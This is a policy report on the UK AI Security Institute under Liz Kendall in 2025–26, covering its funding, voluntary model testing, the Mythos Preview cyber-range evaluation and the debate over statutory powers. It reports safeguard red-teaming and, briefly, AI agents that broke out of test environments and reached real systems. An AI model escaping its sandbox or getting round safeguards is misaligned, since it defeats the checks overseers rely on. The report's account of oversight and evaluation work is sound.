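# Liz Kendall and the UK AI Security Institute, September 2025 to July 2026

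## The institute and the minister responsible for it

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and look for ways to reduce the risks they find. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025. Liz Kendall, the Labour MP for Leicester West, succeeded Kyle as Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology in early September 2025. She was responsible for the institute, which was part of her department (DSIT), until 20 July 2026. In the week she left, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the centre of government.

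### What the institute does

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document, explains why the government wanted to do this work itself. AI companies did their own safety research, but to no common standard. Only governments could test for some dangers to national security, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. For example, to judge whether a model gives real help with a chemical weapon, a tester must know what correct help would look like. Ministers also could not make good policy on a technology they understood poorly.

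The institute's main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. To measure ability, testers give a model tasks of known difficulty and count how many it completes, then repeat the test on newer models to find a trend. The institute published such results in its first Frontier AI Trends Report, released while Kendall was in office. The technology news site DIGIT reported that models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task, which calls for up to ten years of experience, for the first time. The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. To test safeguards, evaluators act as attackers and try to get a model to give help that its developer has trained it to refuse.

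As well as misuse by people, the AI Security Institute studies "loss of control", the risk that AI systems act against human direction. Its *About* page of June 2026 listed research on whether models behave as intended, whether they can copy themselves or do AI research unaided, and how people can oversee a model that is somewhat misaligned.

In the annual report and accounts that DSIT (2026) published on 14 July, Emran Mian, the department's permanent secretary (its most senior civil servant), said the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The institute put its funding at £66 million per financial year. DSIT set aside £240 million for the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year and about 0.4% of the department's research budget. The two figures may not count the same things, but they suggest that funding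 is steady rather than growing.

In June 2026 the institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The institute therefore already had direct access to the prime minister's office while it was part of Kendall's department.

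### Who answered for it

Under the British constitution, a minister answers to Parliament for what the department does, including work the minister had no part in. In its accounting officer system statement, which sets out who is accountable for what, DSIT (2026) wrote that the secretary of state and her junior ministers had "a duty to Parliament to account, and be held accountable" for the department's policies, decisions and actions. They do this by answering questions from MPs and peers, making statements, and appearing before select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs that examine each department.

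Kendall answered to MPs for the institute's remit, but Mian, as principal accounting officer, was personally accountable to Parliament for spending public funds properly and getting value for them. If the institute had wasted its budget, MPs would have called Mian to explain.

The institute was part of the core department, where authority ran from Mian through directors general to directors and their deputies. It was not among the arm's-length bodies that DSIT named in the same statement. Arm's-length bodies are more independent of ministers. They include UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, and the Information Commissioner's Office, each of which has an independent board and its own accounting officer. The institute had an advisory board, whose members included the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, but the board had no legal authority.

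The institute also had no statutory footing, meaning that no Act of Parliament set out its existence and powers. In July 2025, before Kendall arrived, an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give it statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a junior minister at DSIT, replied for him that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In October a peer asked about binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for Kendall's department, described a body committed to "rigorous, scientific research" into the most serious emerging risks (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The institute still had no statutory footing when the Lords returned to AI legislation on 16 July 2026, four days before Kendall left. In that debate, a minister promised a "regulation for growth Bill" and called the institute "world-leading" (Westminster Brief,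 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, transcript).

Without a statutory basis, the institute depended on companies' consent to test their models, and ministers could easily change it. Kyle renamed it without a vote in Parliament. He announced the new name at a conference in Munich and explained it to Parliament ten days later in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). The same day, he wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications (Kyle, 2025).

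### What Kendall could decide, and what she did

Kendall could steer the institute through its budget, remit and senior appointments. She could also sign agreements on the government's behalf and decide how to use the institute's findings in public. The institute's technical staff ran the tests and decided what each one had shown.

The evidence is clearest on money, though even that evidence is more about the department than about Kendall personally. The government had already set its four-year research total at £86 billion when she took over. She quoted the figure on 10 September 2025, at her first Commons questions as technology secretary, according to the transcript republished by Westminster Brief. The institute's £240 million came out of DSIT's share of that total. It is not clear from the accounts how much of the £240 million Kendall settled and how much she inherited. Her department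 confirmed the funding, which runs for almost four years after her departure.

Kendall left the institute's remit largely as Kyle had set it. Kyle's statement covered chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and included a warning about risks from the models themselves. Lloyd's answer of October 2025 covered the same subjects.

The priorities around the institute did change. In December 2025, after the change of ministers, DSIT replaced its three internal "outcomes" with four. It reported on the institute under "technology you can trust", an outcome with "a particular focus on keeping children healthy online". Officials tracked this outcome with only one statistic, the share of adults who had encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online. None of the ten entries in the department's register of principal risks at the end of March 2026 was about advanced AI. This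 is good evidence of how DSIT reported its work, but weaker evidence of how its ministers spent their time.

Appointments and agreements are harder to trace to Kendall. The institute still had an interim director a month before she left, and Mian credited the institute itself with having "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers" (frontier models are the most capable at a given time).

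Kendall explained the institute's purpose in speeches but left it out of two more formal accounts of her work. Her foreword to the annual report covers new sites for data centres, a fund for British AI companies, quantum computing, skills and children's safety online, but not the institute. Mian, in the statement that follows hers, called it the world's leading government capability for research on AI safety and security. The other account is a letter of 18 December 2025 to Onwurah's committee, in which Kendall (2025) explained how she would measure success. Under trust in technology, she named the Online Safety Act and a cyber security bill. The letter is limited evidence of her priorities because she was following up points that committee members had raised, so its contents reflect their interests as well as hers.

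### Kanishka Narayan's part

Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister for AI, answered most of the questions about the institute. He was a parliamentary under-secretary of state, the lowest ministerial rank, and held the post from 7 September 2025 to 20 July 2026, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026), by the law firm Akin, lists the institute, semiconductors and online safety as part of his brief.

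MPs address written questions to the secretary of state, but any of the department's ministers may reply. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the department's modelling of risks from frontier AI was adequate. Narayan replied on 5 March that the government had set up the institute to deepen its understanding of those risks (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Later that month he answered a question about AI that might evade human control, writing that the institute had found many vulnerabilities in models through its testing. In June he answered a question about data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from) and again pointed to the institute as a centre of expertise. Lloyd answered for the department in the Lords, including a question in March about the institute's capacity and its partners abroad (Lloyd 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

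Narayan also spoke for the department in the Commons chamber. On 20 May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach to testing. He replied that the government had "ongoing conversations on further policy", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

Kendall took some questions on AI policy herself. At that first session in September 2025, an MP reminded her that Kyle had warned of catastrophe if people lost control of highly capable AI, and asked whether she would bring in an AI bill. She answered that it was early days and that she would act wherever action was required. She delegated the detail to Narayan, who answered on the department's behalf, but as its head she remained responsible.

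### The end of DSIT

Kendall was in post by 8 September 2025, when she announced a change to online safety law, and she left on 20 July 2026, the day Burnham named his first cabinet. *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), the official list, includes both her and Kyle among the ministers who left government. Young (2026) reports in *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe* that she used her parting statement to defend her work on British control over AI and the ban on social media for under-16s.

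The next day Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, set out the break-up of DSIT in a written ministerial statement. Science and support for new industries went to an enlarged business department. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. Responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the institute went to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. Smith said the changes would take practical effect that day "where possible" (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*). Computer Weekly reported that the Sovereign AI Unit, which Kendall's department had set up to invest in British AI firms, went to the business department rather than to the Cabinet Office with the institute.

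Official descriptions of the institute's new place in government differ slightly. Smith and the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, placed it in the Cabinet Office. Two days after the fact sheet, *AI to power change at the heart of government* placed it in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. These descriptions are compatible because the new office includes 10 Downing Street and the core parts of the Cabinet Office.

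The same office houses an AI Taskforce that directs the government's AI strategy. Lord Vallance, who had just left ministerial office, chairs it. According to Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*, he reports directly to the prime minister, while the taskforce reports to the cabinet secretary and to Narayan. Burnham had promoted Narayan to minister of state for AI, attending cabinet but not as a full member, and split his post between the Cabinet Office and the business department. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, doubted that this made matters clearer. AI policy was spread over three departments, and Ball could not tell how much of it, if any, Narayan would oversee from day to day.

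MPs on the Business and Trade Committee had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute during the changeover. The committee asked in July 2026 for a meeting but had no confirmation until September, when the institute offered a date on which members would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained on 7 September to Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, and copied the letter to Narayan, who had succeeded Kendall as the minister responsible for the institute.

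Later that month Leung gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and prime minister's adviser, for personal reasons, and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the taskforce. Burnham and Narayan paid tribute to her in the Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). At the end of November the institute's two directors published an open letter to the prime minister on its website, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

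## Testing models before release without legal powers

In voluntary pre-deployment testing, a developer lets an outside body examine a model before release, although no law requires it to. The AI Security Institute relied on this voluntary access throughout Kendall's tenure. On 28 October 2025 Narayan told MPs that the institute had tested over 30 models since November 2023, working with developers both before and after release. Ministers repeated the figure in April 2026, as did DSIT in July, so "over 30" is a minimum and not a running count. The figure also doesn't show how many of those models the institute examined before release.

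### How a test works

The process starts with an agreement between the government and the company. The published agreements are memorandums of understanding, which state what each side intends but are not legally binding. Kyle signed those with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The one with Google DeepMind dates from December 2025, when Kendall was in office. Many details of the access to models are private.

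The company then gives the institute a version of the model, which may differ from the one it releases. Developers save "checkpoints", or snapshots, as they train a model, and a later checkpoint can be more capable than an earlier one. A test result therefore applies to a particular checkpoint.

Testers measure what the model can do and try to defeat its safeguards. Before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in 2026, the institute, the US government and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests.

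The institute gives developers its results in private. Mian told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in March 2026 that this is because the discussions involve classified or commercially sensitive material (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). He said that companies had responded well and had strengthened their models' safeguards. Narayan made a similar claim in April, writing that the institute's findings led to "tangible changes" before release. Both claims are plausible, but they are hard for outsiders to check because the discussions are private. The public sees summaries, such as the Frontier AI Trends Report and the institute's posts about individual models.

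*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot compel companies to take part in testing and depends on their goodwill. The institute also cannot stop a company from releasing a model after a worrying test result. It can test the model again after release if it can get access, and ministers can warn the public.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

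The best-documented test during Kendall's tenure is of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is a set of "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

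These challenges test separate skills, but a real attack on a company may take dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to work through from beginning to end. One range, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and the institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

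A model that finishes three of only ten attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is stronger evidence of progress because every attempt contributes to it.

The scores may underestimate the model's ability, because each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and performance was still improving at that limit. But the range was easier to attack than most real targets. It had no human defenders or defensive software, and actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty. The testers had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once it had network access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

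Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial ones. A newer checkpoint soon did better, finishing "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, so the ability was no longer limited to one company's model.

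### The open letter and the doubling claim

On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Kendall and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly and companies to obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections. They also pointed businesses to the free warning service of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ.

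The letter shows what the government gained from access. Without the test, ministers would have had to rely on Anthropic's own account of its model. The ministers did not mention that the simulated networks lacked defenders, but their advice fitted the evidence well. If a model can break into weakly defended systems, basic protections are the right place for most companies to start.

The letter was less precise about the pace of change. It told businesses that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months "previously". The institute's measurement covered only the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could complete.

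The institute measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks in a fixed set and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then works out how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It calculates the doubling time by fitting a curve to the best models' results over time.

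The institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d* in a year. The table uses this formula to show what a 16-minute limit would become after a year at each published doubling time.

| Doubling time | Where the figure appears | Growth in a year | 16 minutes becomes |
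|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Institute's estimate of November 2025 | 2.8-fold | 45 minutes |
| 5 months | Narayan's statement of September 2026 | 5.3-fold | 84 minutes |
| 4.7 months | Institute's estimate of February 2026 | 5.9-fold | 94 minutes |
| 4 months | Kendall and Jarvis's letter of April 2026 | 8-fold | 128 minutes |

The institute's published estimate of 4.7 months rounds to five, not four. Doubling every five months gives about five-fold growth in a year, compared with eight-fold for doubling every four months. Kendall and Jarvis did not explain their figure. They may have had a newer estimate that included Mythos Preview, which beat the earlier trend by a wide margin. Results from METR, an American non-profit that measures the length of software tasks in a similar way, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The letter's figure of four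 months was therefore reasonable for software and cyber tasks, though shorter than the institute's published estimate.

The wording is harder to defend, because measurements of the length of cyber tasks cannot show that models' abilities in general, in biology or persuasion for example, doubled at the same rate. An earlier UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, had applied the eight-month figure only to "some cyber tasks". After Kendall left, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, was precise again, telling MPs that the length of cyber tasks models could "reliably complete" had doubled every five months since late 2024. But the sentence before Kendall and Jarvis's claim was about cyber capabilities, and many readers would have understood the claim in that sense.

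Some of the change from 8 months in the November estimate to 4.7 in the February one may reflect a better measurement of the same period, because the February estimate covers progress since late 2024, including months before the November estimate. The AI Security Institute did describe the change as an acceleration, and it found that the newer figure stayed between 4.1 and 5 months when any one model was left out.

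The test set also had too few hard tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The institute could tell that the newest models were ahead of the trend, but not by how much.

### How Washington affected the institute's access

The Mythos evaluation depended on Anthropic's consent, but access to American models also depended on the US government. Two months later, on 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to switch both off for every customer to comply. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws.

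The order came too late to affect the institute's pre-release tests. On 16 June a minister told the Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before release, and had used that access to identify risks.

It is less clear whether the institute could go on using the models after 12 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order covered cyber defenders from partner countries, so there was no general exception for allies. On those terms, the order would have shut out the institute's British staff. The minister's answer does not settle the question because it referred only to the period before release.

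The US Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with checks on users' nationality, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations, according to SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. Kendall left office less than three weeks later.

The institute lost access in September, under Kendall's successor. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute for testing, although similar American organisations had received it, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described press reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from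 the institute until American agencies had tested them.

An American official told Politico that this was because "they're American companies", and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the request.

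The Trump administration reversed the request in October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on the 12th. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the first reports of the request and of its reversal. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had launched it almost six weeks before the reversal.

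### The dispute over statutory powers

Before Kendall arrived, the government had promised to legislate. In June 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle would make testing before release mandatory. On 8 July Clark replied that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" to deliver on its manifesto. Ten days later she answered the question about statutory powers for the institute without mentioning a bill.

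Kendall's department did not revive the promise. In October 2025, Narayan answered a question about how mandatory testing would affect the risk to the public. He described the voluntary system but did not assess a compulsory one. On 28 April 2026, two weeks after the open letter, he answered a question about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive abilities. Like Clark the previous July, he wanted existing regulators to oversee most AI in the settings where people use it. Under that approach, a medical regulator oversees AI in hospitals and a financial regulator oversees AI in banks, but no one regulates the underlying model itself.

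Regulation at the point of use works well when the user is a hospital or a bank, but it works badly against the danger described in the open letter, because no regulator supervises criminals who use a model to break into companies. For that kind of misuse, the developer is the easiest party to regulate.

At the Lords committee on 3 March 2026, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch asked whether the government still intended to put the institute on a statutory footing and, if not, how the institute could intervene when it found something really dangerous. Mian answered that collaboration with companies had been "very successful so far". Kendall then spoke about chatbots that children use and about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which she said had broken British law. Jones asked whether the plan was to proceed case by case instead of creating an overall statutory responsibility. Kendall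 said it was, and that the government was looking at individual cases in which AI was visibly "causing problems".

Neither of them named a way for the institute to intervene. Kendall's examples also involved harm that had already appeared in products on sale, which a government can identify and then ban. Testing before release is meant to find dangers before they cause harm, and a case-by-case approach gives ministers no power at that stage.

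There was still a serious case for the voluntary system, because companies had given the institute early versions of their best models and might share less with a body that could punish them. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan told MPs on 20 May 2026 that the institute was one of the few laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they released models. While that remained true, a legal power would have done little to improve the institute's access, though it could have provided a way to act on the test results.

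The models withheld in September weakened this argument, and incidents involving AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) added to the pressure. On 7 September Narayan told MPs that agents had broken out of test environments and reached real systems over the summer. After one such incident in its own testing, the institute stopped the relevant work, published an investigation and began to tighten its controls, including those on agents' internet access. All the incidents happened during testing or development, so a law that covered only the release of finished models would not have prevented them.

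The government responded on 12 October with the measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It said it would:

- explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to protect essential services from AI risks, including loss of control;
- look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses;
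- plan with the NCSC and the institute for incidents that involve AI agents;
- extend the use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems, after pilots that had dealt with over 1,000.

It also confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models again, after work with the developers and the US government. None of the measures gave the institute a right to see a model. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The press release also quoted him telling companies not to release a system if they could not control its risks, though he had no power to make them comply.

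Within days, the government went further and tabled a new clause for the bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world, according to Smith's (2026) opinion piece for the website UnHerd, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. If Parliament passed such a clause, it would end the purely voluntary approach that Kendall had defended seven months earlier.

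MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, wanted a wider framework. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British law on AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers over access to models and of any power to restrict or halt a release. The committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It also wanted controls on how companies train and use models internally, which would address the summer's incidents more directly than a power over releases.

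The hardest question for supporters of a bill is how to enforce it abroad. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the committee accepted that they are outside Britain's jurisdiction. In March Lord Duncan of Springbank had asked Kendall what she would do if American companies refused British conditions. She pointed to the Online Safety Act, under which the regulator Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its relevant worldwide revenue or have its service blocked in Britain. A testing law could use the same penalties, since most developers want British customers. But had such a law been in force in September, it would have required Anthropic and OpenAI to share models that the White House was asking them to withhold. They might have responded by delaying release in Britain.

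Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead concluded from the events of September that the institute should make itself less dependent on early access, by helping British testing firms grow and by developing ways to verify what AI companies say about their models.

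## What Kendall said the institute was for, and its partners abroad

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wanted the institute to rely less on American companies. Kendall wanted the whole country to do the same, and in April 2026 she presented the institute as one way to achieve this. She gave three speeches on AI in the first half of 2026 and described the institute's role differently in each.

### How she described the institute

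In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (2026), given on 28 January, Kendall argued that Britain should concentrate on getting people and businesses to use AI rather than try to beat the United States or China at building data centres. She said Britain was "uniquely placed" to set standards for that use. She called the institute's expertise a "huge advantage" and listed it with Britain's universities, data and "pragmatic" approach to regulation.

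She did not explain how the institute's work would lead to such standards. The institute mostly studies dangerous abilities. A hospital choosing software to summarise patients' notes needs to know how often the software makes mistakes, which a test of hacking ability doesn't measure. Both kinds of test need reliable methods of measurement, so the institute could plausibly help with standards for everyday use, but this was not its main job. Later in the speech, when Kendall discussed the public's confidence that AI is safe, her example was her dispute with Elon Musk over Grok.

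On 3 March she gave the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee a description closer to what the institute's staff did, saying that they identified risks in new models and worked with companies to reduce them. She credited Rishi Sunak's Conservative government with setting the institute up, and compared it to NICE, the body that decides which treatments are worth their cost to the National Health Service. She said NICE was a British invention whose methods had spread around the world, and that the institute was "very much in that category".

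The comparison with NICE works well for the spread of methods but less well for authority. The health service in England normally has a legal duty to pay for medicines that NICE recommends, while nobody has to act on the institute's findings.

By 28 April, three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Kendall was describing the institute as a source of influence and resilience. She gave a speech that day, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank. She said she was "extremely proud" of the AI Security Institute and that many countries wanted to work with Britain on AI security. She also told reporters that these countries wanted to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

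Kendall overstated two things at RUSI. She said the institute had "tested and verified" Anthropic's claim that Mythos could discover new software vulnerabilities. The institute's published tests measured how well the model attacked practice targets, which is only indirect evidence for that claim. She also repeated her open letter's claim that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, though in June she limited it to "some model capabilities".

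Kendall gave the June speech on the 9th at London Tech Week, an industry conference. *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* mentions the institute once, as an example of the "world-leading organisations" that put Britain in a good position to benefit from AI. Most of the speech was about investment in British AI companies and chips.

### Where it stood among her priorities

On 8 July, twelve days before Kendall left office, Onwurah asked her to name her most significant achievements. The transcript, House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), records three:

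- more backing for British AI companies, including a £500 million investment fund and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware;
- the ban on social media companies providing services to under-16s;
- her work for women in science and technology, including a taskforce and a charter on maternity leave and pay for researchers.

Nobody mentioned the institute in the rest of the session, which ran to 105 questions. The MPs asked about subjects including research funding, online safety, a pharmaceutical deal with the United States, stolen phones and data centres. Their silence about the institute is as striking as Kendall's, since the Mythos evaluation was only three months old and the American order against Anthropic's newer models had ended the week before.

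Kendall's answer is not strong evidence that she thought little of the institute, because Onwurah had asked what Kendall had achieved, and Kendall had inherited the institute from Kyle and the Conservatives. But she had also left it out in March, when the Lords committee asked for her priorities. She named economic growth, sharing the benefits of technology while keeping children safe online, and better public services. She praised the institute over an hour later, when a peer asked about AI governance.

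The investment fund alone was worth about twice the institute's four-year budget of £240 million. Kendall seems to have thought the institute already worked well, and to have spent her effort on things she could start herself.

### The argument from AI sovereignty

At RUSI, Kendall made the institute part of a larger argument about "AI sovereignty". For Britain, she said, sovereignty meant fewer "over dependencies" and more "leverage over the issues that matter most". She rejected the meaning some countries give the term, which is making everything themselves, from energy and chips to the models. She argued that a country gets leverage by being "an indispensable partner". She proposed that Britain become one by investing with its allies in technologies where they had an edge, and by combining efforts with them on resilience, including AI security. The institute was her main example of what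 Britain could offer on security.

She did not set the argument out formally, but it depends on three claims:

1. Britain cannot control everything that goes into AI.
2. A country can have leverage without full control if others need something that it provides.
3. The institute's skill in evaluation is something that others need in this way.

Kendall told the Commons committee in July that the AI supply chain runs from metals to chips, data centres and models, and that "no one country can control it all". At RUSI she said that five companies controlled 70% of the world's computing power for AI.

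It is also true, within limits, that being needed gives a country leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so every country that wants those chips has a reason to care what the Dutch government thinks. But the Netherlands restricted sales of the machines to China after pressure from Washington, which suggests that a stronger ally can decide how a country uses even a monopoly.

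The claim about the institute is the weakest of the three. ASML's position is strong because its customers have no alternative and the Dutch government can stop its exports. Many of Britain's allies also lacked a good alternative to the institute, because few governments could test unreleased models from all the leading companies. But the United States had its own institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

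Britain also could not easily threaten to withhold the institute's knowledge, because the institute publishes many of its methods and gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Stopping would undermine its aim of improving testing everywhere. Sharing this work gives Britain goodwill and a say in how other countries test AI. Both are valuable, but they are weaker than leverage, because an ally can accept the help and still disagree with Britain on other issues.

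Leverage over the American companies is even harder to gain. They get help with their safeguards and a government's confirmation of what their models can do, which is more credible than their own word. A company that refused to cooperate would lose this, but the institute would lose more, because its knowledge goes out of date with every release and it must keep asking for access. Its knowledge of earlier models did not prevent the interruption of September 2026.

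Lord Duncan had pressed Kendall on this problem in March. When she cited Ofcom's powers over Grok, he asked what she would do if the United States as a whole "pushed back", given that Britain had no equivalent product. She replied that she did not believe in a "blanket approach" and wanted companies to follow the law. Her leverage over Grok came from access to British customers, not from evaluation.

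Kendall's claim about resilience was better supported. A government can use test results to warn businesses, as the UK government did after the Mythos evaluation, and to protect its own systems, even if the developer changes nothing.

By July, Kendall herself was looking elsewhere for leverage. When Onwurah asked her about the dominance of American companies in cloud computing, Kendall answered that Britain did not yet have enough "sovereign control and leverage", and that its strengths were in new kinds of AI model and in chips. She did not mention evaluation, perhaps because the question was about data centres. But the answer fits her speech of 9 June, in which she again called for Britain to be an "indispensable partner" and supported the idea only with investment plans.

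### The international network

Kendall said at RUSI that Britain "chairs" the "international network of AI Security Institutes", getting both the role and the name slightly wrong. Britain is the "Network Coordinator" of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

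The members founded the network as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, ten months before Kendall took office. They confirmed its new name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, when Britain also became coordinator. Britain's leading role therefore began under Kendall, although the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, quotes Narayan and Beaumont rather than her.

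In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, which the institute summarised in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what they are testing before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain their results are. Evaluators should also test in several languages, because a model's safeguards may work differently in each. The members had not settled how much to publish when the details of a test could help someone misuse a model. They also disagreed about how flexible a standard report should be.

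The institute added that it would lead work on fuller guidance later in the year, so it had already planned this guidance when Kendall promised it for July in her RUSI speech.

The network met in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed the guidance, its first best-practice document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute dated a companion article 8 July. The Australian government published a page about the guidance on 24 July, four days after Kendall left. The network probably finished the document in her last weeks in office.

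The document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is a practical manual for outside organisations that test AI models. It covers tests that a computer marks, often using another language model as the examiner. Evaluators should first define exactly what they want to measure, then check that an existing test measures it. They should find out whether the best models score too highly for the test to separate them, and whether a model may have seen the questions in training, which would inflate its score. They should also compare a sample of the automatic marks with human judgements.

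Much of the advice is about making comparisons fair. Evaluators should mark every model's answers by the same criteria, but the same prompt may suit one model and make another look less capable than it is. To find the most that each model can do, evaluators may need to adjust the prompts for each, and they should record every change.

This is useful advice for a new testing organisation, but it leaves out most of what had interested other governments in April. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards or tests of AI agents, such as those on the institute's cyber ranges. Many of its practices also apply to agents, according to the document, and the members said they would give agents particular attention in later guidance. The document also does not explain how to build new tests or interpret results.

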